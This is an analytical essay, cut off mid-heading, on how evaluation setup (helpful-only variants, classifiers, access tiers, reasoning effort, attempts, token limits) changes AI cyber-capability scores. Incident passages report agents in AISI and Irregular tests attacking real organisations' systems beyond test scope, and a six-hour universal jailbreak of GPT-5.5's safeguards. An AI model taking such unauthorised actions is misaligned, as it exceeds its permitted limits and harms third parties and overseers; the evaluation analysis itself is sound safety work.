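Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test models both before and after mitigation and report both results. Testing before mitigation measures underlying capability, and testing afterwards shows whether the safeguards work. They argue for both because the same result on one test can call for opposite decisions, depending on the result of the other.

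| | The released model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability before mitigation** | Probably safe to offer as a service, and even to publish the weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability before mitigation** | May be safe as a restricted service; the developer should keep the weights private and guard them against theft | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any kind of release |

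To illustrate the scheme, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they needed questions that models trained to refuse would still answer. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make chemical weapons. The questions were worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused, so the scores could serve as a minimum estimate of what the models knew.

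For the other half of the comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that sounded more like a real attacker's. They kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model had complied.

o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10–15%. If one regards 60% accuracy as dangerous, o1 and GPT-4o are equally capable but need different treatment. OpenAI could offer o1 as a service while protecting its weights, but would have to improve GPT-4o's safeguards first. If one puts the danger line at 80%, all four models are acceptable for now, and GPT-4o's willingness to comply becomes a warning about its successors. A test of capability alone would have missed that warning.

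The study demonstrates the argument well, but its measurements are rough, and the researchers present it as an illustration rather than a safety assessment. Compliance with 10–15% of 39 requests means four to six answers. Five out of 39 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 27%, so the study can't rank the three models with lower compliance rates, although GPT-4o's much higher rate is unlikely to be chance. Both danger lines were hypothetical. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking. A chemistry question can test knowledge without asking for anything harmful, but testing whether a model can write an exploit means asking it for one, which is the request it is most likely to refuse.

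Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that one test is sometimes enough, because a model that can't do anything dangerous even when it tries is safe however rarely it refuses. They reply that developers also need to know whether their safeguards will hold for later models. This is a fair point about planning, but in making it they concede that a single test can settle whether today's model is safe, provided the variant tested really was trying.

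OpenAI argues that GPT-5.5 falls below the company's highest cyber risk level because it produced no complete exploit in a test against hardened software, including browsers. That result would be worthless as evidence of inability if the model had simply declined to write exploits. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 kept up research campaigns for several days, found promising memory faults and gained partial control in some cases. The company attributes the failure mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue. This account rules out wholesale refusal, but not a reluctance to take the last steps.

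Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that building a helpful-only version for such tests, outside the normal training process, creates another model that could be stolen, and a particularly attractive one to thieves. They think strict access rules can deal with this risk.

### Results from two variants at once

CAISI's experts saw a marginal gain from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5 in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and in choosing targets. They switched to a reduced-refusal checkpoint whenever the launch version of GPT-5.5 refused, so the result can't be attributed to either variant alone.

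It is sensible to test the launch version on every task and use a reduced-refusal checkpoint only for the tasks it refuses. If the launch version solves a share p of the tasks and refuses a share r, and the checkpoint solves a share s of the refused tasks, the combined score is p + s·r, which lies between p and p + r. If the checkpoint is worse at hacking in some way, the weakness affects only the results on the refused tasks. If a tester used the checkpoint for everything, the weakness could affect the results on any task.

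Ordinary customers had only the launch version, so the combination overstates the capability available to them. It is a better measure of underlying capability, but the experts could switch only when they noticed a refusal, and a model can also hold back less visibly by giving a vague answer. OpenAI also doesn't say whether CAISI had a similar substitute for GPT-5.3-Codex. If it didn't, part of the marginal gain could come from having fewer refusals. Readers could separate these possibilities if OpenAI reported how often the experts switched, on what kinds of task, and what they used for the older model.

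CAISI also found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of CTFs and a vulnerability-discovery benchmark. OpenAI's remark about combining variants applies only to the expert probing, and the card doesn't identify which checkpoint produced these scores or AISI's.

Publishing only the best score from several variants creates a related problem. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. In OpenAI's summary, either Sol or the railfree version set the record on several biology benchmarks, and the figures come from the "strongest reported configurations". The best score is useful for estimating the most the model can do, but picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance. If two variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the higher score would exceed the true value by about 1.7 points on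 average. On a test of reproducing biological AI models from published papers, the railfree version reached 85% and GPT-5.5 reached 82%. That 3-point gap could come from chance or the lack of refusals as easily as from new skill.

### What else changes when refusals go

The bounds p and p + r assume that removing refusals changes nothing else about the model. In the best-known counterexample, McCaslin and colleagues note that o1's "post-mitigation" version scored higher than its "pre-mitigation" version on two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's system card. If the versions differed only in refusals, this could happen only by chance. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful-only may damage its performance. Alternatively, OpenAI's pre-mitigation version may have been an earlier snapshot that had missed some useful training. Under either explanation,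 a helpful-only score is not necessarily an upper bound on what the released model can do. Astra's mixed results on two biology tests also suggest this.

Most cyber evidence comes from open-weight models, where researchers can run the original and an altered version side by side. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four such pairs on 30 small security tasks, with five runs per task.

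| Model | Original, tasks solved | Less restricted version, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |

In the fourth pair, the altered version of Llama 3.1 8B could not follow the format for calling tools, so it failed for reasons unrelated to security. Fewer refusals do not explain the higher score of the altered 31B Gemma model, because David and Gervais found no refusals in the original model's transcripts. By the formula, a model that solves 0.7% of tasks and refuses none should still score 0.7% after the alteration, but the altered version scored twenty times as much. The altered Gemma models also did better on ordinary coding tasks, where there is nothing to refuse, so the alteration changed how the models worked in general.

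Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran a similar comparison with newer models, testing original and altered versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on 78 CVE-Bench tasks and 120 CyberGym tasks. In CyberGym, the model reads vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, then must write an input that triggers it. The altered DeepSeek solved three fewer CVE-Bench tasks than the original and two more CyberGym tasks, differences that could easily be due to chance. The two GLM versions tied on CVE-Bench. The only clear difference was on CyberGym, where the altered GLM solved 36 tasks and the original solved 22 (p = 0.037 after correction for four comparisons).

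It is hard to attribute that gain to fewer refusals. An AI reviewer found no refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the original models, though the excerpts were incomplete and nobody had checked how reliably the reviewer would spot one. When Zabihi and Pelaseyed examined results from commercially hosted versions of GLM on the same 120 tasks, the original did better. The hosted versions may have had different weights, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that result.

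The alteration did so little for DeepSeek because the model rarely refused in the first place. Saebo and colleagues tested the same release and counted five refusals in 1,290 requests (a refusal rate of 0.4%), so removing refusals could gain almost nothing. The leading closed models refuse far more, and a helpful-only version could make a large difference to their scores. The open-weight results therefore don't show that refusals are unimportant to cyber scores in general. Third parties also made these altered versions without the original developer's data or training process, and a developer could presumably remove refusals with less damage to the model's capabilities.

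Bowen and colleagues made their own helpful-only versions of five Llama 3 models, and the results suggest that knowledge survives this change better than performance does. Scores on the multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed within two points of the originals, but results on the 39 open-ended questions were more mixed. The newest 70B model originally answered 15% correctly and refused 64%, so it succeeded on a little over 40% of the questions it attempted. Its helpful-only version still refused 21% and answered 23% correctly overall, so p/(1 − r) would have considerably overestimated its score. The smallest model fell from 15% correct to 5%, below the supposed minimum, even though its refusals had almost disappeared. These differences amount to three or four questions, and the researchers themselves don't put much trust in the open-ended scores.

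A developer can check for such side effects by running both variants on tasks that neither would refuse, as David and Gervais did with ordinary coding. For a cyber test, suitable control tasks would be programming work of similar length and difficulty. If the helpful-only version scores as well as the released model on these tasks, a difference on the attack tasks probably comes from refusals. If it scores lower, its cyber score is probably too low as well, and the developer should publish both variants' cyber scores and treat the higher one as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

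## Filters and access checks around the model

Switching off an outside filter can't change a model's skills, as removing its refusals can, because the filter is separate software and the weights stay the same. It can still greatly change a cyber score. Astra's scores of 2.4% and 92% on exploit writing came from the same model at two levels of access. The phrase "the deployed model" is ambiguous because OpenAI and Anthropic each deploy the same weights in several ways at once.

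### The layers around GPT-5.5

A request to GPT-5.5 has to pass several safeguards, and only the refusal training is in the weights. OpenAI reports in the system card that GPT-5.5 followed its cyber policy on 92.8% of a set of cases drawn from real use, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI chose hard cases for this set, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic.

OpenAI uses a two-stage monitor, separate from the model's weights, to block high-risk responses. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the blocking to large-scale automated vulnerability research and building exploit chains, except for users in Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders.

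After reviewing a suspicious account, the company can also tighten the filters for it, suggest that the user apply for Trusted Access, or ban the user.

Capability benchmarks don't usually measure this account-level safeguard. They treat each attempt as independent, even when they report pass@12. But an attacker who tries twelve times from one account could be detected through monitoring on any of those attempts. Even a test with every filter switched on may therefore overstate what a persistent attacker could get from a single account, although attackers can open new ones.

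### Two meanings of "safeguards off"

A tester can switch off the outer safeguards, use a variant that refuses less, do both, or do neither.

| | Outer safeguards on | Outer safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary refusal training** | GPT-5.5 as most customers use it | The Claude models in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 |
| **Refusals reduced or removed** | GPT-5.5-Cyber, which vetted organisations use under monitoring | A helpful-only model that a developer tests without filters |

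Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is unusually clear about which safeguards were in place. The models ran without Anthropic's usual classifiers and monitoring, but they kept their safety training and were not helpful-only versions.

A score from such a test may still understate the model's underlying capability because the model could refuse, so the bounds p and p + r also apply. OpenAI's phrase "reduced-safeguard configurations" could describe any cell of the table except the top left.

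### Two users of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of what users get with and without vetting. One prompt asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, either a notice says the system has flagged the chat, or the model declines and offers defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. A user with Trusted Access gets the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and documentation.

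Even for vetted users, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refuses to run the exploit against a live target. Only the separate GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that. OpenAI also continues to block Trusted Access users from credential theft, stealth, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems.

The gap between the two users therefore depends on the kind of test. On a benchmark of exploit writing, someone with Trusted Access could probably get close to the model's full ability. On The Last Ones, which requires an agent to steal credentials and move between machines, the same person might do little better than an ordinary user unless the filters classified the range as an authorised exercise. AISI's range scores don't necessarily show what either user could achieve. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI stressed that its results may not reflect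 what ordinary users can get.

OpenAI chose these examples, and one response per prompt can't show how often the difference occurs. The cause of the difference is also unclear. OpenAI describes Trusted Access as reducing classifier refusals, but in one version of the default example the model itself declines, and loosening a classifier wouldn't change that. Perhaps OpenAI also gives the model different instructions for vetted accounts, or the model declines this request only some of the time.

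OpenAI has since split the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In late November 2026, it listed reduced refusals on GPT-5.5 for both tiers. The rules are stricter for newer models. Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else on GPT-6.2 Astra, and they get reduced refusals on the original Astra only if their organisation also has approval for Red. Independent researchers normally can't apply for Red, so one with Blue access would be unlikely to get close to the 92% that OpenAI reported for Astra "with Daybreak Blue".

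Reduced refusals are off by default, so approved users still have to turn them on in the controls for their workspace or project. An approved tester who overlooked the setting would evaluate the model with ordinary access and might report the results as vetted access.

Anthropic uses different product names for different levels of access. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Separate names make it easier to tell which group's access a score reflects, but a reader who doesn't know the weights are identical could mistake the difference in safeguards for a difference in capability.

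### The July 2026 incident at AISI

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran agents based on seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in all. It deliberately gave the agents live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure underlying capability. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

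AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also emphasised that no model had escaped from a sealed environment, since AISI had provided the internet access.

The actions came from 10 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3%) and nine of Mythos 5's 43 (about 21%). Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the same run. A significance test on these figures would be misleading because the runs weren't independent. Some agents, including the GPT-5.6 Sol one, used things that earlier agents had left online.

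Other test conditions probably contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although AISI notes that some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, according to OpenAI, but gave no rules for using the open internet. AISI writes in its technical report that the need for such rules had not been clear, partly because the models "were trained against a constitution", a written set of principles for their behaviour. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the passage.

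That remark also suggests that AISI was testing models with their normal training, not helpful-only versions. The evidence is stronger for Mythos 5, because "constitution" is Anthropic's word for its principles. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI used had ordinary or reduced refusals.

The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers had attacked real targets. Willison (2026) also quotes the label from AISI's technical report, "GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber classifiers", which is much more informative than the model name alone. OpenAI made the same distinction in its response, stressing that the test conditions "did not reflect ordinary deployment".

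### Incidents in Irregular's tests

Anthropic had disclosed similar problems a few days earlier. It reviewed 141,006 cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. One involved Opus 4.7, one Mythos 5 and one an unreleased research model. Irregular had built the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left it enabled. A later search found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

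Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and attributes several customers' disclosures to a single test scenario. Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, so the two accounts don't quite match. Irregular may have been describing only the scenario that several companies shared.

OpenAI was one of those customers. In its 4 August post, it names GPT-5.6 Sol in the AISI case but refers only to "OpenAI models" in the Irregular case. Readers therefore can't tell which product was involved in the Irregular incident, or which safeguards were missing beyond OpenAI's general description of both incidents.

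### What the incidents show about released versions

AISI agrees with OpenAI that the configurations AISI tested were not commercially available. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two actions therefore came from a system that ordinary customers couldn't use. The point is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the partners with access to the model also use it without cyber safeguards. These partners are vetted, so AISI's statement may be literally true, but they normally use the model without classifiers. Internet access isn't unique to tests either, since many customers connect their agents to the internet.

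Anthropic claimed in July that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents. It later tested this claim by running the records of the first three incidents through its classifiers. Anthropic found that the classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, and one flag is enough to end a session. A separate safeguard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, checks each action before it runs and would have caught two of the three incidents.

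This is good evidence that a Fable 5 customer would have found it very hard to reproduce the incidents. It doesn't show how the model would behave on work that looks nothing like hacking, where a cyber classifier might not trigger. Anthropic tested this with simulated software and data engineering tasks that a model could complete only by crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Because the tasks had no legitimate solution, these rates don't predict how often the models would do this in everyday work. But the tendency they measure comes from the weights, which Mythos 5 shares with Fable 5.

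Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively and acted recklessly, and it was most concerned about Mythos 5. It still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The classifier replay doesn't test this claim, which is separate from the one about filters.

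OpenAI's post reports no similar replay for GPT-5.6 Sol. The configuration was unusual, as OpenAI says, but that doesn't show that the usual one would have stopped the two actions. One run in 35 is also far too little data to estimate how often a released version would do the same.

The incidents have also changed how later tests are run. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep agents off the internet by default and to end any run that leaves the agreed scope. AISI is building tighter network controls into its ranges. The same weights could score lower under these restrictions if an agent can no longer download a tool it needs.

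### Safeguard results from the wrong version

Readers can also credit a released model with a safeguard result from a test of a different configuration. During pre-launch testing, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration issue "in the version provided" prevented AISI from checking whether the final ones worked.

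There were at least three configurations: the one AISI jailbroke, the faulty one it received later, and the one OpenAI launched. The six-hour figure applies to the first. For the third, readers have only OpenAI's report that it blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from a separate set of campaigns, in which outside experts attacked the system to find weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone tried AISI's jailbreak again. Even if someone did, blocking a known attack is easier than withstanding another six hours of attempts by the people who devised it.

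Press coverage added to the confusion. The Decoder placed the configuration issue in "the deployed version", which would mean the public product had the fault. OpenAI's wording suggests the fault was in the copy it gave AISI. OpenAI's account is probably more accurate because OpenAI supplied the copy, though the company also has an interest in making the fault seem less serious.

Safeguard results can go out of date faster than capability scores. The weights in a snapshot never change, but a developer can adjust a filter at any time without renaming the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gives no date or version for the safeguards that AISI broke, so a later tester who got a different result couldn't tell whether the filters were better or the attack was less skilled.

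## Reasoning effort and parallel computation

Changing a model's reasoning effort, the setting for how much reasoning it does, can greatly change its cyber score even when the weights and safeguards stay the same. Many developers offer levels such as low, medium, high and extra-high.

These levels are only labels, and the amount of extra thinking they produce varies. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared sessions in which Claude Opus 5 could think for up to 32,000 tokens per request with sessions in which the limit was 4,000. The sessions were indistinguishable because the model typically thought for only about 400 tokens per turn under either limit. Some of the machines in the study didn't record a separate effort setting, so the researchers couldn't tell afterwards what it had been.

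Effort is also separate from the token limit, which caps the total a model can use before the tester stops the run. Suppose the limit is 2.5 million tokens. A model that uses 5,000 tokens per step can take 500 steps, while one that uses 25,000 can take only 100. Raising the effort without raising the limit could therefore lower the score on a long task.

### More attempts at the same task

Testers can also raise a model's score by allowing more attempts, even though the model is no better at hacking. If a model has a 26% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78%. With 12 attempts, that rises to 97%. In general, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

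GPT-5.5 averaged 26% on CyScenarioBench in Irregular's tests. If it had a 26% chance on every challenge, five attempts at each would give a score of 78%, but its actual score over five attempts would almost certainly have been lower. According to OpenAI, it solved 7 of the 11 challenges and never solved the other four. If its chance on those four was zero, it must have averaged about 41% on the other seven, and five attempts at each challenge would give an overall score of at most 59%.

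The formula gives too high a figure because it treats every task as equally hard. Real test sets contain some tasks that a model nearly always solves and others that it nearly always fails, and extra attempts add little on either kind. Published results show how large the difference can be, including tests of a small hacking model in *Cyber-Zero* (2025) and results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

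| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI expert tasks | 66.7% | 90.5% (5 attempts) | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4, AISI expert tasks | 52.4% | 71.4% (5 attempts) | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% (4 attempts) | 96.2% |
| Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% (4 attempts) | Almost 100% |
| Cyber-Zero-14B, NYU CTF Bench | 7.7% | 9.6% (2 attempts) | 14.8% |

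The number of attempts can change which model ranks first. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest score over five attempts but the second-highest on a single attempt.

Which measure is more realistic depends on the attacker. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) allows ten attempts on the grounds that real attackers have multiple opportunities. OpenAI scores CVE-Bench on single attempts, partly because defenders may notice repeated attempts. Both arguments are reasonable. An attacker analysing a copy of a program at home can fail as often as they like, but one already inside a company's network may get only one chance.

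A generous pass rule can also hide how unreliable a model is. OpenAI's cyber range requires only one success in 16 trials, so a model that completes a scenario just 4% of the time has a roughly even chance of passing.

### AISI's token limits

AISI has used at least three token limits. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task when estimating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability (80% in AISI's headline figures). In its pre-launch tests of GPT-5.5, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt at its narrow tasks, which include the expert-level CTFs, and 100 million per attempt at its ranges. Performance was still improving as runs approached those limits.

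AISI writes that the 2.5-million limit "understates what frontier models can do", and that recent models benefit most from a higher one. It keeps the low limit to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

With the 2.5-million-token limit, GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of AISI's six longest narrow tasks, but it solved the task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Anyone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model lacked a hacking skill, when it had run out of tokens.

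AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect more broadly. About 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. For the strongest current models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so under a lower limit both snapshots of Mythos Preview would have had the same score of zero.

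The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A low limit therefore holds back newer models more than older ones, even when it is the same for all of them.

More computing doesn't always help. AISI found that scores on a health benchmark stopped rising within the usual limits, and it thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within security. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, models solved more tasks as their budgets rose, though some gained much more than others. On a test of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of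 its competitors.

The researchers in that study took finished runs and calculated what each model would have scored if they had stopped it earlier. This method is useful because a tester can get a whole curve of score against budget from one set of high-budget runs. The curve may be slightly too pessimistic at the low end, because a model that knew it had a small budget might have worked differently.

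### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

A product can also do parallel work for a single request, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro does with the same underlying model as GPT-5.5. This resembles pass@k, except that a pass@k tester checks every attempt and counts the best one, while a product that returns one answer has to choose or combine its attempts without that check. If the product only picked one of k independent attempts, its score could not exceed the ordinary model's pass@k, but it could do better if the parallel lines of work shared what they found.

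The GPT-5.5 system card reports separate results for GPT-5.5 Pro on only one cyber test, CVE-Bench. Both GPT-5.5 and Pro scored slightly higher on it than earlier models. OpenAI did not run the CTFs on Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. The table of cyber range results has no column for Pro, and the results from Irregular, CAISI and AISI are all for GPT-5.5.

Skipping the CTFs was sensible because a saturated test can't show an improvement. The missing range result probably matters little too. GPT-5.5 failed only one range scenario, and since 16 trials weren't enough to pass it, a few more probably wouldn't have helped. Missing results matter more for long tasks that GPT-5.5 sometimes solves. On CyScenarioBench, a product that could recognise its own successful attempts might score well above 26%.

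OpenAI let GPT-5.5 pursue many lines of investigation at once in the test on hardened software that it used for its risk rating. The company therefore did not base the rating only on what one ordinary run could do, although it doesn't describe the parallel setup as Pro.

OpenAI has treated the ordinary model as a stand-in for Pro since at least August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations with parallel computing because the existing results were "strong proxies". I think this is more convincing for tests of whether a model will refuse than for tests of what it can do, because people pay for the parallel setting expecting it to do better on hard problems.

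One biology test shows the risk of using one variant's score in place of another's. On the questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% expert baseline when refusals did not count as successes, and Pro scored 81.67%. A reader who saw only GPT-5.5's score would have concluded that this generation was still below expert level.

However, the result is weak evidence that Pro has more knowledge. The set has 60 questions, so Pro's score corresponds to 49 correct answers and the baseline to 48. With so few questions, the standard error is about 5 points. OpenAI later suggested that the test might be saturated and that small differences on it could be noise. Its later comparison also implies that GPT-5.5 scored more than 84.1% when refusals are counted as correct, which would put the ordinary model above the baseline too.

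Other biology tests gave mixed results. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4, while Pro scored 8.29 points higher. Both gains were far below OpenAI's 30-point threshold for further investigation. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, Pro scored 0% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. Parallel computing can affect scores, but these results are not enough to infer Pro's cyber score from GPT-5.5's.

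### The same model at different effort levels

Few public studies have run one model on cyber tasks at several effort levels. Most of these comparisons are small side experiments in papers on other topics. *Cyber-Zero*, the 2025 study in the table above, varied the number of attempts instead of effort. Three papers from autumn 2026 give figures for effort. *CyberBinGym* tests whether agents can turn software patches into exploits, *SWE-Test* tests whether they can find inputs that trigger a flaw, and *Reveree* tests reverse engineering.

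| Study and model | Lowest setting tested | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberBinGym*, Codex, easier of two goals | 6 of 20 | – | 18 of 20 |
| *CyberBinGym*, Codex, working exploit | 0 of 20 | – | 5 of 20 |
| *SWE-Test*, GLM-5.1, with feedback | 25.0% | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| *SWE-Test*, GLM-5.1, without feedback | 6.7% | 3.3% | 18.3% |
| *Reveree*, Claude Opus | 51.7% | 48.3% | 44.8% |

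*CyberBinGym* reports the most dramatic result, a rise from 6 to 18 that is much too large to be luck. The five extra exploits are less certain, since a simple paired test on the same 20 tasks gives p ≈ 0.06. The paper compares no reasoning with maximum reasoning, so a user who moves from medium to high should expect a smaller change. The reported cost also rose from $2.33 to $31.42, and the time from about 22 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes.

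In *SWE-Test*, the highest setting did best both with and without feedback. But with 60 trials at each level, the differences between low and high effort could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17 with feedback and p ≈ 0.10 without).

*Reveree* seems to contradict the other two, because Opus did worse at each higher effort level. But the scores fit a set of 29 challenges, which would mean that Opus solved only one fewer challenge at each step. That difference is far too small to show that more reasoning effort made it worse. In the same study, Codex improved from 24.1% at its baseline setting to 34.5% at the highest, but scored below its baseline at medium.

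These studies suggest that reasoning effort can greatly change a cyber score, and that readers cannot predict by how much. No standard correction exists for converting a medium-effort score into a high-effort one.

Outside cybersecurity, the effect of reasoning effort varies more between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 general tasks. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 scored 61.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.2%. At high effort, they scored 60.2% and 55.9%. The gap shrank from 27 points to 4, almost entirely because Gemini improved. If something similar happened in a cyber test, two testers who chose different effort levels could report very different gaps between the same models.

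Higher reasoning effort can also worsen performance. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can train other models, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best on it at medium effort. At high effort it used almost twice as many tokens, and the researchers think it did worse because it more often had to compress its record of earlier work to make room. The next model they tested, GPT-5.3 Codex, did better at high effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found across eight models that higher effort often raised the total score, but a model could still fail tasks it had solved at lower effort.

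### Which setting a report should use

Testing at the default setting is a fair way to measure what most customers get, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker can usually change the setting without technical skill. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for how much effort the model uses. A developer can also change the default without changing the weights, which would make scores from different months hard to compare.

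A maximum makes more sense for judging risk, but there are two kinds. *Claw-Eval* uses each model's highest reasoning budget for its main results. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra give "the maximum at any effort", meaning the model's best score at any effort level. Opus would score 44.8% in *Reveree* under the first rule and 51.7% under the second. OpenAI's rule is better for estimating what a model can do, because an attacker can also pick whichever level works best. However, it exaggerates performance a little, as does publishing only the best variant's score, and the tables don't show which effort level produced each score.

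Reporting scores at several effort levels avoids most of these problems. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves showing how performance changes with effort. For ExploitGym, it plots success against output tokens, under two-hour and six-hour time limits. Readers can compare two models that used the same amount of computing, even if their developers mean different things by "high". They can also see whether a score was still rising when the test ended, in which case it is only a lower bound.

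The main objection is the cost of full curves for 100-million-token range runs, but smaller tests can be cheap. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) ran three models with thinking on and off, for 10,620 runs in total, at an estimated $2,760, or about 26 cents per run. For expensive tests, a developer could run every task at the highest level and repeat a sample at lower ones. AISI is also trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks, which would give testers a reason to stop there.

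Recording the reasoning level used in a test takes almost no effort. Meta does this well in its report on Code World Model, a small open-weight coding model that it compared with three others. One table lists each model's instructions, the settings that control randomness in its output, its maximum output length and its reasoning level. Only gpt-oss-120b had adjustable levels, and Meta ran it at high and included "high" beside its name in the results. Meta also discloses that each model had ten attempts at each hacking challenge, 15 minutes per attempt, and only two tools.

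Meta limited each run to fifteen minutes, explaining that successful runs usually finished well before then and that extra time added almost nothing. That limit was reasonable for models that solved at most 11 of 40 Cybench exercises, but it would be a poor one for Astra, which needed 29 hours to produce its first working chain of browser exploits.

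## Versions fine-tuned towards or away from cyber work

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected material. Unlike a change of effort setting, it changes the weights, so it can add hacking skill as well as alter what the model refuses. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.5-Cyber to serve vetted defenders. In 2025 it also fine-tuned an attack version of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to estimate what criminals could turn it into, and kept that version private. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed hacking material from the training data to make the model worse at hacking.

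### GPT-5.5-Cyber

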